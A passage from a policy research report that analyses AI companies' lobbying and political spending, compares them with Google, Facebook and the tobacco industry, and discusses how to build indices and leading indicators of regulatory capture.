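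Spending also responded to the threats. Issue One reported the industry's lobbying in early 2026 alongside a run of major losses in lawsuits. But spending does not always rise with the threat. Google cut its lobbying spending by almost two thirds between 2018 and 2020, partly by dropping outside firms, while the government was building its antitrust case. This timing does not show that the cut led to the lawsuit, because the investigation was public more than a year before the suit and concerned conduct that began much earlier.

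The older companies still run far larger lobbying operations than the AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174, or 57%. Issue One reported that Alphabet had 111 lobbyists by the second quarter, up from 88, while Meta still had 86. Thirty-one lobbyists from outside firms represented at least two of the six companies, so adding up each company's lobbyists counts some people more than once.

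A long series of lobbying figures also has to follow either Google or its parent, Alphabet, throughout, or the switch will look like a jump in spending. Issue One put Alphabet's second-quarter lobbying at $5.3 million, compared with the $3.57 million reported for Google alone. Alphabet owns other businesses with their own interests in Washington, including the driverless-car company Waymo.

### AI companies at the same age

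Comparing this year's spending by Anthropic with this year's spending by Meta mostly shows that Meta is older and larger. A fairer comparison takes companies at the same age and adjusts for inflation. The adjustment is

spending in 2025 dollars = reported spending × (2025 price level ÷ price level in the year of the spending).

US consumer prices rose by about 75% between 2003 and 2025, so Google's $80,000 of lobbying in 2003 becomes about $140,000.

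The table covers companies at about five and about ten years after their founding. OpenAI's lobbying total is the $2.1 million it reported for January to September 2025 plus the $890,000 for the last quarter given in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Its revenue of about $13 billion comes from press reports. Anthropic's figure covers only six months and is in 2026 dollars. The older companies' lobbying figures come from OpenSecrets, and their revenue figures come from their annual accounts.

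| Company | Age | Period | Lobbying, adjusted for inflation | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 2003 | $0.14 million | $55 |
| Facebook | 5 | 2009 | $0.31 million | $270 |
| Anthropic | 5 | January–June 2026 | $3.53 million | $220 |
| Google | 10 | 2008 | $4.2 million | $130 |
| Facebook | 10 | 2014 | $12.7 million | $750 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 2025 | $3.0 million | $230 |

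At five years old, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on lobbying in six months as Facebook had in a full year at the same age, and 25 times as much as Google had. At ten, OpenAI spent less than a quarter of what Facebook had and about 70% of what Google had. So when companies are compared at the same age, the claim that AI companies lobby earlier and more heavily than the previous generation holds for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

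The founding date is also a poor starting point for OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and had little to sell for several years, whereas Google and Facebook had a widely used product almost from the start. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 2025 was OpenAI's third year, and $3 million looks high compared with the older companies. Researchers should publish the comparison using both dates, since neither is clearly right.

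Comparing companies at the same age also doesn't adjust for the political situation. Few members of Congress were proposing laws about search engines when Google was five. By the time Anthropic turned five, states had passed AI laws, Congress was debating whether to override them, and the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Google might well have spent more in 2003 under the same conditions.

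### Lobbying as a share of revenue

A company's revenue shows roughly how much money it has to draw on and how large its business interests are. Anthropic's unaudited revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026), up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

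The published accounts of third-quarter lobbying give a combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia but no separate figure for Anthropic. A reasonable starting point is the $1.97 million in its own report for the second quarter. If it spent the same amount again, then

$1.97 million ÷ $17 billion = 0.0116%,

or about $116 for every $1 million of revenue. If its lobbying grew by 23%, the increase that POGO found for the three companies together, the figure would be about $143. POGO's combined total of $7.5 million provides a ceiling. Even if Anthropic had spent all of it, the figure would be only $441.

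Nolan's growth rates make it possible to work out revenue for the two previous quarters and repeat the calculation.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Lobbying | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $1.01 million | $720 |
| Q1 2026 | about $4.7 billion | $1.56 million | $330 |
| Q2 2026 | about $11.6 billion | $1.97 million | $170 |
| Q3 2026 | $17 billion | $1.97–2.42 million (assumed) | $116–143 |

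Anthropic's lobbying spending roughly doubled in a year but fell by about four fifths as a share of revenue. The share fell even under the ceiling of $441. Correct readings of the same filings can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the company was rapidly building up its political operation, depending on whether one tracks only dollars or only the share.

The dollar amount spent on lobbying matters more to a legislator than its share of revenue, because seven lobbyists can hold the same number of meetings whether their employer earns $1 billion or $17 billion. The share better indicates how much further spending could rise. If Anthropic had still spent $720 per $1 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, its lobbying would have cost about $12 million, twice the $5.9 million that Gold reported for Meta.

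Anthropic's political spending relative to revenue is now similar to Meta's, which was about $130 per $1 million of revenue in 2025. Google spent about $33 and Amazon about $25. Amazon's figure is low partly because its retail business brings in a lot of revenue but little profit, so revenue overstates what the company can easily spend on politics. Profit would be a worse measure for AI companies, because Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter and spending can't be meaningfully expressed as a share of a loss.

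Lobbying is also only part of what Anthropic spent on policy in those three months. In July, it made a second $20 million gift to Public First Action, about ten times what it spent on lobbying in the previous quarter. Including the gift raises its spending from $116 to nearly $1,300 per $1 million of revenue. The gift does not count as lobbying, but comparing only lobbying misses most of the money when a company prefers to fund other groups. Older companies also have spending of this kind that nobody has fully counted.

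### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The study it describes, by Birhane and colleagues, found 249 cases of 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news stories. One of the most common patterns was an effort to control the story told about regulation, especially by claiming that it stifles innovation.

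But the researchers looked for patterns that earlier work had established, so they were likely to find similarities. Nearly every regulated industry says rules hurt innovation, and sometimes the claim is true. The overlap is a reason to collect the same data on AI companies as on tobacco companies, as the index of tobacco industry interference already does for governments. It isn't evidence that AI companies have been as successful. One of the researchers said they could not draw a causal link between attempted capture and citizens' loss of power.

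The biggest difference between AI and tobacco is how much people knew about the harm. By 1986 a regulator could say that passive smoking caused lung cancer and judge a proposed rule by how much smoke it kept away from people. Carpenter and Moss require claims of regulatory capture to use an independent standard of the public interest, and this evidence provides one. Some harms from AI are well documented, such as biased decisions about job applicants, but experts disagree about the size and likelihood of the most serious ones. A company that argues against a safety rule for frontier models may be protecting its profits, or it may be right that the rule would not help. By the late 1980s, it was hard to argue that rules against smoking would not help.

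AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in what they say about their own products. Tobacco executives publicly denied what their own staff had written privately. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 comparing the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so a leaked memo in which one of them called AI dangerous would reveal little. Private requests to officials that contradict a company's public position, or test results that it kept from a regulator, would be more useful, because a company that warns about future dangers can still hide present ones.

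AI companies are split over regulation, which also makes a single industry total harder to interpret than it was for tobacco. Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic first gave to Public First Action when Leading the Future was planning to spend $125 million on the other side.

Tobacco companies were not completely united. The small cigarette maker Liggett broke with its rivals in 1997 and admitted that smoking causes cancer. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, later supported the bill that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Its main rivals opposed the bill, arguing that the bill's limits on advertising would lock in Philip Morris's lead. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), found in the company's files that it hoped regulation would make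 it look more legitimate and its business more predictable.

As with Philip Morris, an AI company's public support for a safety law that its rivals oppose doesn't reveal the company's motive. Researchers could investigate Philip Morris's motive only because courts had opened its files.

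## Can the separate measures be combined into one index?

A composite index of AI companies' political influence might combine their lobbying, election spending and hires from government into a single score from 0 to 100. Readers could then see which company ranks highest and whether the scores are rising. The arithmetic is easy, but the ranking depends on how much weight each indicator gets, and nobody knows the right weights.

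### Building an index

Mazziotta (2024), in slides from Italy's national statistics institute, lists ten steps for building an index. The essential ones are:

1. Decide what the index should measure and choose indicators for it.
2. Deal with missing data.
3. Put the indicators on one scale.
4. Weight them and add them up.
5. Test how the ranking changes under other reasonable choices.

Here is an invented example with three companies.

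| Company | Lobbying | Election spending | Former officials hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $5 million | 6 |
| B | $12 million | $10 million | 10 |
| C | $4 million | $30 million | 2 |

A common way to put such figures on one scale is to give the lowest company 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value).

For example, B's lobbying score is 100 × (12 − 4) ÷ (20 − 4) = 50. The last three columns below add up the scores with different weights.

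| Company | Lobbying | Elections | Hires | Weights 60/20/20 | Weights 20/60/20 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 | **70** | 30 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 100 | 54 | 42 | **57** |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 | **60** | 33 |

The ranking is A, B, C if lobbying gets the most weight and C, B, A if elections do. There is a good case for either weighting. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named private advocacy as important far more often than donations, which supports giving lobbying the most weight. But those interviews took place before AI super PACs existed, and a super PAC can threaten a legislator's career, which is a reason to put elections first.

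Equal weights put B first, but they still involve a judgment about how much each activity matters. In this example, hiring one more former official raises a company's score as much as spending another $2 million on lobbying, and nobody has evidence that the two are equivalent. It would be more honest to publish the range of ranks each company gets under different weights. Under the three sets of weights above, A and C each range from first to third and B from first to second, though weights of 45/45/10 would put B last.

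The scale can also change the ranking. Suppose a fourth company spends $105 million on elections, while its lobbying and hiring fall within the existing range. C's election score drops from 100 to 25. With the most weight on elections, C's total falls from 60 to 15, which moves it from first place to last even though its own activity hasn't changed. In an index that runs for several years, the same effect could lower a company's score while its political activity was growing. To avoid this, researchers should set the ends of the scale in the first year and keep them.

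### Scoring governments instead of companies

*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) scores 100 governments on how well they protect health policy from tobacco companies, as Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires. Civil society groups in each country answer 20 questions using public information. The questions cover seven subjects, including the industry's part in making policy, unnecessary contact with officials and conflicts of interest (Global Tobacco Index, 2025). A lower score means less interference. Brunei had the best score, 14, while the United States scored 94 and the Dominican Republic 98.

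The scores depend partly on how hard people look for interference. University of Bath's *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) explains that a higher score means "more evidence of tobacco industry interference has been uncovered". A country with active investigative journalists could therefore look worse than one where nobody investigates, although the questions on transparency partly correct for this. Most countries' scores also cover only two years, while those of the ten newcomers cover more than five, which leaves more time for interference to come to light.

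Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In Assunta's figures, 22 countries scored between 53 and 59, so a six-point change could move a country about 20 places.

Scoring governments would have some advantages for AI. Regulatory capture concerns what governments do, and researchers could ask the same questions in countries with very different disclosure laws. They also wouldn't have to decide how much of a trade association's campaign to attribute to Google or Meta.

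But the tobacco questions would not transfer well. Governments lose points for cooperating with the industry, and at least 20 lost them for activities such as training sessions and joint work against smuggling. By that rule, the UK's AI institute would lose points for testing models with developers' help, which is one of the main ways it finds out whether the models are dangerous. Instead of contact, an AI version would have to score safeguards, such as whether a government discloses its meetings with companies and limits officials' dealings with future employers. This would be better than a ranking of companies for finding governments at risk of capture, but it would not show which company had influence, or in which direction.

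### Keeping direction separate from effort

LobbyMap, which assesses companies' lobbying on climate policy, scores each company's position separately from its intensity. According to *LobbyMap Methodology*, analysts at InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, collect up to several hundred pieces of evidence on each company, including consultation responses, executives' statements and financial filings. The position score runs from 0 for full opposition to climate policy to 100 for full support. The intensity score measures how active the company is, whichever side it takes. An oil company and a wind-power company could have the same intensity score and opposite positions.

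LobbyMap also takes account of trade associations. InfluenceMap calculates

overall rating = company's own score × (1 − *W*) + its associations' score × *W*,

where *W* is the weight given to the associations. If a company scores 80 on its own but its associations score 30, its rating is 60 when *W* is 0.4 and 70 when *W* is 0.2. This makes it harder for a company to support a policy in public while paying an association to oppose it. AI companies belong to trade associations too, so an AI index would need something similar.

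The direction score needs a benchmark, and LobbyMap takes one from the UN's climate science panel and from government bodies responsible for meeting the Paris Agreement. No body has comparable authority over what AI policy should achieve. Researchers could instead record whether each company supports or opposes specific policies, such as federal pre-emption, without judging which position is better. InfluenceMap acknowledges that its method doesn't assess a company's effect on a particular decision. The method also leaves out undisclosed meetings, think tanks and lobbying consultancies, so it mainly measures visible attempts at influence.

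### Asking the companies that lose out

The World Bank instead used a survey of managers to measure state capture in former communist countries. *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture* (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000) describes the 1999 survey, which covered about 3,000 companies in 20 countries. It asked managers how much their businesses had suffered from the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions, from the central bank's mishandling of funds, and from private contributions to political parties. Each country's index is the share of managers who reported a moderate or major problem, averaged across these practices.

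Managers in some countries might simply complain more, so Hellman and colleagues compared the managers' answers about telephone service and exchange rates with the actual number of phone lines and currency swings. They found little sign of national bias.

The survey also linked capture to company growth. In *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann report that in countries with a lot of capture, the companies that engaged in it grew more than twice as fast as others. But companies as a whole grew less than half as fast there as in countries with little capture. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI, where the data mostly cover companies' efforts to gain influence.

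However, most of what AI companies are known to do would not count as capture in this index. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) defines state capture as shaping laws and rules through private payments to officials, and influence as shaping them without such payments. (Hellman and Kaufmann later argued that capture can also be legal.) An AI survey would need different questions, and could ask a few hundred start-ups, publishers and business customers whether larger companies' influence over specific rules had harmed them. The answers would need checking, since a start-up that has lost a fight over a bill has a reason to blame its rivals' influence.

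### Counting news articles

Birhane and colleagues provide the most detailed list of what an AI index might include. They sort companies' methods into 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles (such as the revolving door), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles but did not intend this count as a score, writing that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs".

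As with job moves, a count of articles measures news coverage as well as companies' conduct. Suppose a company holds 100 private meetings with officials one year and journalists report five. The next year it holds 80 and journalists report ten. The count doubles although the company held fewer meetings. In Birhane and colleagues' data, lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers gathered themselves but in only 3% of those from Reuters. The Reuters articles contained about two mechanisms each around the AI summits of 2023 and 2024, and about three around the 2025 summit. Companies may have become more active, or Reuters may have written about their activity in more detail.

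The way the researchers selected articles would also distort any ranking of companies. They kept only Reuters articles whose headlines contained at least one of 17 terms, which included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not Anthropic. They did not rank companies, but a ranking based on their data would probably undercount cases involving Anthropic.

Two researchers labelled each article separately and often disagreed about what it showed. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled the differences by discussion. Another team might have reached a very different total. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking existing copyright and privacy laws, which isn't political influence unless it changes what government does.

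### Scorecards for AI companies

Existing scorecards for AI companies mostly measure things other than political influence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. One of these areas could include an item on policy, but it would hardly affect the overall grade. If one of the ten indicators for information sharing covered lobbying, and the six areas and the indicators within each had equal weight, lobbying would determine one sixtieth of the grade.

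Anthropic came first in July 2026 with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These grades are a poor guide to what the companies want from government. A company could test its models thoroughly, earn a good grade, and still lobby against a law requiring those tests.

The organisations behind all these instruments have aims of their own.

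| Instrument | Who does the scoring | Position of the people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco index | Civil society groups in each country | Want tobacco companies kept out of health policy |
| LobbyMap | InfluenceMap's analysts | Say they take no position on policy, but score companies against the Paris Agreement's goals |
| State capture survey | Company managers | The World Bank and its partner were supporting the move to market economies |
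| Birhane and colleagues' study | Two researchers for each article | Want policymakers to treat AI companies' power as an emergency |
| AI Safety Index | A panel of outside experts | The institute's president has criticised companies for lobbying against binding safety standards |

The last entry refers to Max Tegmark, whose remarks appeared in The American Bazaar. A scorer's position can affect which questions they ask and how they read ambiguous evidence, though it doesn't make the score wrong. It also gives critics an easy way to dismiss the score. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* reported that when New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd in the tobacco index, the minister Casey Costello questioned the priorities of the Cancer Society, which had filled in the country's answers. For an AI index, people with opposing views on regulation could score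 the same evidence separately and publish the items on which they disagreed.

### An index or a plain table?

An index is most useful when there are too many cases to compare by eye. LobbyMap now covers 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations, according to InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Scores*, and few people would read a table of that size. An index also attracts attention. A minister is more likely to have to explain a fall of 51 places in a ranking than a change in one row of a table.

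For frontier AI companies, a table of separate series is better than a single index. Six companies and seven indicators make 42 numbers, which fit on a page. Each number stays in its own unit, and a column can show which side the company was on. Readers who want a ranking can apply their own weights.

A table can also show two measures that conflict. White reports in *Election results* that super PACs focused on AI and cryptocurrency achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but that only 72% of their money in those primaries was on the winning side. An index would have to use one of these figures or average them, which would hide the difference.

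Missing data are a bigger problem for an index than for a table of separate measures, where researchers can mark a gap as "unknown". To build an index, they have to replace every gap with a number before adding up the scores. If they enter zero for gifts that a company doesn't disclose, the company can lower its score by disclosing less.

Companies could also lower their scores by moving money into channels that the index leaves out. Suppose company A in the example cuts its lobbying from $20 million to $12 million and gives the other $8 million to a nonprofit that runs advertisements about AI policy. With the original scale and the most weight on lobbying, its score falls from 70 to 40 and it drops from first place to second, even though it spends as much on politics as before.

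The tobacco industry has already switched channels similarly. Assunta found that where companies failed to stop health ministries and other parts of the executive from tightening the rules, they turned to members of parliament, who are often less well covered by safeguards against industry influence.

AI companies and their executives already give political money through several channels. An index that counted only companies' own gifts to super PACs would leave out the personal gifts from OpenAI's president and his wife to Leading the Future, and Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit Public First Action. If a table has separate rows for executives' gifts and gifts to nonprofits, readers can see one figure rise as another falls when companies switch channels.

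## Which indicators would forecast regulatory capture?

A table of separate indicators records what companies are doing, but a legislator who wants to prevent regulatory capture also needs to know which pending rules are most at risk. That requires leading indicators, which change before the event they are meant to forecast. No set of leading indicators for capture has a track record. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that no index ranks US agencies by how captured they are and that capture has no accepted unit of measurement. A forecaster therefore has to start by choosing an event that people can later agree did or did not happen.

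### Three events that people could judge

Each of these definitions relies on documents, so that two people with different politics should usually reach the same answer.

- **Weakened rule:** An agency's technical staff recommend a requirement in writing, and a company asks in writing for a weaker one. The final rule is at least as weak as the company's version, and the agency publishes no new evidence to justify the change.
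- **Rule that shuts out rivals:** A leading developer asks in writing for a licence, test or fee. The agency adopts it, although its technical staff advised that a cheaper requirement would reduce the risk just as much. Compliance costs smaller competitors at least five times as large a share of their revenue as it costs the developer.
- **Dropped case:** Enforcement staff recommend action against a company in writing, and the company then contacts the agency's leaders. They close the case without publishing an answer to the staff's evidence.

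Suppose an agency's staff advise that outside testing should cover the ten most capable AI models. A company asks for a threshold that only three models would meet, and the final rule covers those three. If the agency gives no new evidence for the change, the rule counts as weakened.

A forecaster needs definitions that cover both weak and strict rules because, as Coglianese observes, people on the left tend to see capture in weak laws and people on the right in strict ones that burden small firms. The forecaster also needs to define "weaker". Experts told Wei and colleagues they worried about rules that move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Such a rule could be as long and demanding as the original, so the definition should compare what each version requires of the developer.

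Staff sometimes disagree, as they did in the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Google, so the definition has to specify in advance whose advice counts.

None of these events is enough to prove capture under Carpenter's tests. Technical staff can be wrong, and an agency's leaders may have good reasons to weigh costs differently. In Coglianese's example, an industry persuades a regulator to cut a rule's cost from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The public may be better off if the original rule would have cost far more than it was worth. The definitions also miss capture that leaves no written request, such as when a regulator has come to share the industry's view. It would be safest to call these events suspected capture and have a panel examine a sample in depth to see how many were actually capture.

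### Why forecasting is hard

Forecasters learn from past cases of regulatory capture, but Moss and Carpenter acknowledge that few are well documented. Frontier AI has even fewer cases, since most of the rules are new or unfinished.

Capture can also go undiscovered for decades, as it did with tobacco, and this delay can make a warning sign look like a good sign. Suppose researchers study 100 rules from open agencies and 100 from secretive ones. Companies captured 20 of the open agencies' rules and 30 of the secretive agencies' rules, but researchers have so far discovered 15 of the 20 and only 10 of the 30. Their data show a capture rate of 15% for open agencies and 10% for secretive ones, so secrecy appears to protect against capture.

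Lobbying spending can be a misleading indicator of capture because companies spend more when regulation threatens them. Anthropic, for example, spent a record amount on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, when the government was being unusually tough on the company.

Finally, bad rules have causes other than capture. Coglianese lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence, any of which can produce a rule that happens to suit a company. An indicator might therefore forecast bad rules well but be useless for forecasting capture.

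### How much should a warning sign change the forecast?

The value of a sign depends on how often it appears when there is no capture, as well as how often it appears when there is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

probability of capture after seeing the sign = *p* × *h* ÷ [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*],

where *p* is the probability before seeing the sign (the prior), *h* is how often the sign appears in captured cases, and *f* is how often it appears in uncaptured ones.

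The numbers below are invented. They assume that 20 of every 100 rules end in capture, so the prior is 20%.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in captured cases | 80% (16 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Appears in uncaptured cases | 50% (40 of 80) | 10% (8 of 80) |
| Probability of capture if the sign is present | 16 ÷ 56 = 29% | 10 ÷ 18 = 56% |
| Probability of capture if the sign is absent | 4 ÷ 44 = 9% | 10 ÷ 82 = 12% |

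Seeing the rare sign raises the probability of capture from 20% to 56%, even though it appears in only half of the captured cases. Seeing the common sign raises it only to 29%, because that sign also appears in half of the uncaptured cases. Anyone who studied only scandals would think the common sign was the better indicator, because it appears in more of the captured cases.

Rising lobbying spending is probably common whether or not capture follows, because companies on both sides of a dispute spend more when an important rule is at stake. A rise is therefore weak evidence that capture is coming. Flat spending is somewhat more informative, lowering the probability of capture to 9% in this example. In practice, though, a company's lobbying total can stay flat because it has moved money to a nonprofit or a super PAC.

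Forecasters also have to be careful when combining signs. If the two signs were unrelated except through capture, seeing both would raise the probability to 67%. But if the rare sign never appeared without the common one, seeing both would be no more informative than seeing the rare one, and the probability would stay at 56%. Many signs of capture probably do occur together. For example, an agency that keeps its drafts secret is likely to keep its meetings secret too.

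The prior matters as much as the signs. A forecaster who thinks that companies capture only 5% of rules would put the probability of capture at 21% after seeing the rare sign. Two forecasters who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether capture is likely.

### Ranking the candidates

The ranking below gives most weight to how well an indicator distinguishes captured rules from uncaptured ones, because early and complete data are of little use if the indicator appears in both. The last column shows whether that rating is based on studies or on judgement. Even the studies address related questions, such as who wins lobbying fights, rather than capture itself.

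| Rank | Indicator | Timing | Separates captured from uncaptured rules | Public data | Evasion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unexplained changes between drafts | Weeks or months before the final rule | Well | Patchy | Moderate | Judgement |
| 2 | Dropped enforcement | Before the agency's later decisions | Well | Poor | Moderate | Judgement |
| 3 | Reliance on company data | Early | Fairly well | Fair | Moderate | Judgement |
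| 4 | Regulator's technical staff and budget against industry's | Years ahead | Fairly well | Good | Hard | Judgement |
| 5 | Strength of opposing groups | Early | Fairly well | Fair | Moderate | Studies |
| 6 | Share of former company staff among rule-writers | Early | Unclear | Fair | Hard | Studies, with mixed results |
| 7 | Secrecy about testing rules | Early | Unclear | Fair | Moderate | Judgement |
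| 8 | Missed deadlines | Months ahead | Poorly | Good | Moderate | Judgement |
| 9 | Spending totals | Up to several months late | Poorly | Good | Easy | Studies |

The strongest evidence in the table is for ranking spending last, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources did little to predict success. The top indicators are ranked highest because they are close to the moment when influence would change a decision, but nobody has measured how often they give false alarms.

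Researchers can use changes between drafts as an indicator only if the drafts are kept. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that examination teams at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the national bank regulator, had to delete drafts of key documents and did not have to record the internal discussions or conversations with banks that led to important decisions. Drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI were available, so researchers could have recorded the third draft's weaker treatment of large-scale discrimination as a warning sign four months before the final text. Comparing drafts would still miss any influence a company had on the first one.

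Dropped enforcement is also one of the three events defined above, so it can't forecast itself, but it can help forecast what the same agency will do next. An agency may drop a case because the evidence was poor, so the indicator should count only cases that staff had wanted to pursue.

Researchers could measure an agency's reliance on company data as the share of studies cited in a rule's justification that regulated companies wrote or paid for. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest and on work that had not been peer reviewed. But an AI regulator may have no alternative to company data, so a high share is a stronger warning of capture if the agency has ignored data that outside researchers offered.

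A regulator with few technical staff has trouble checking what companies tell it. GAO lists this imbalance between regulator and industry among the factors that can increase the risk of capture, along with job moves between the two, dependence on fees from regulated firms, shared culture and political pressure. This indicator is hard for companies to evade because they cannot easily hide a government's staffing figures. However, an understaffed agency may also write bad rules without industry influence.

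Opposing groups matter because they can notice and object to a bad change, and because lobbies on opposite sides partly offset each other. In AI, however, an opposing group backed by a company, such as Public First, may not object to a rule that suits that company. Forecasters should therefore count the groups that would lose from the specific rule and record who funds them.

### Job moves, secrecy and delay

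Evidence on job moves between government and industry is mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that evidence from the patent office fits capture, while research on former congressional officials fits the explanation that employers want their skills. The patent office study also concerns officials' future jobs. The share of rule-writers who are former company staff measures past jobs, for which deHaan and colleagues found no clear effect.

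Job offers would probably be a better leading indicator than past employment. The favouritism that Tabakovic and Wollmann found rose and fell with firms' hiring, so the risk at an AI regulator may be highest when AI companies are recruiting heavily. The bank regulator already used questionnaires to ask staff about their contacts with banks over jobs, but according to GAO it did not analyse the answers across banks or employees.

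*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with jobs instead of secret payments, because other regulators can see the jobs and learn that leniency is rewarded. If the model is right, companies that use jobs this way have to leave some evidence, though a job through a law firm or consultancy would be harder to trace.

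Secrecy about testing rules is a more ambiguous sign. If a framework is unpublished, like the one the White House reviewed with developers in August 2026, outsiders cannot check whether it favours the companies that saw it. But a government may have a legitimate reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass. Secrecy about who must take the test and what happens if they fail is harder to justify, so the indicator should track it separately from secrecy about the questions.

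Missed deadlines are easy to count, but as with the EU's late AI standards, it is hard to tell obstruction from honest difficulty.

The bank regulator declared that it had no appetite for regulatory capture, but it monitored only two convenient indicators, the tone of its media coverage and whether its examiners rotated between banks as required. The rotation policy covered 23% of the employees in its large-bank office. Officials told GAO that capture risk was challenging to measure, and the agency agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) used the same framework to assess the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The framework draws on economic theory and auditors' standards, and GAO did not test whether the framework's risk factors had predicted capture in the past.

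### Does business win when the public isn't watching?

Public attention may affect how much all these indicators matter. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue. Voters can follow only a few issues at a time. On the rest, politicians have little to fear from voters, and legislators defer to people who seem to know the subject, many of whom work for the companies affected.

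*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines company takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, an issue few voters follow, as well as executive pay, which attracts more public attention. It attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. If that is also true of AI, the super PACs distract from more important activity in committees and agencies.

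American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, partly because businesses unite on issues that voters also notice. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a technical rule that matters to six companies.

Business can win even when an issue has the public's attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Culpepper also found that businesses had become more divided. Such divisions matter for AI because the theory of quiet politics explains why companies beat the public on issues that get little attention, but not which company wins when companies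 disagree with each other.

### AI in 2026: unpopular but not yet a top issue

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In March, 57% had told Blue Rose Research (2026) that AI was moving too fast. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

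But salience depends on voters' priorities, and few voters put AI near the top. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% named AI as the country's biggest issue and 4% put it first or second. In a poll by The Argument, 6% put it in their top two. When Pew Research Center asked voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, AI was not among the answers given by at least 4% (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest just before the election.

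Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports Blue Rose Research data in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. In the Echelon poll, by contrast, AI was ahead of abortion (2%) but behind the environment (6%). AI will look less important when voters choose their top issue than when they rate the importance of each one. To measure whether salience is rising, researchers need to ask the same question every few months.

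Salience also varies between AI issues. Data centres are visible and local, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% opposed having one in their community. Far fewer people pay attention to the rules for testing models. If Culpepper is right, companies should lose on data centres and win on issues that get less attention. The table compares this prediction with four US cases. The attention ratings are judgements, because no poll covers each issue separately.

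| Issue | Public attention | Outcome | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centres | High | Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures | Yes |
| White House Accord | Low during drafting | The administration adopted a text that Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted | Yes |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | Fairly low | No statute by 29 November 2026, although OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted one | No, but the companies disagreed |
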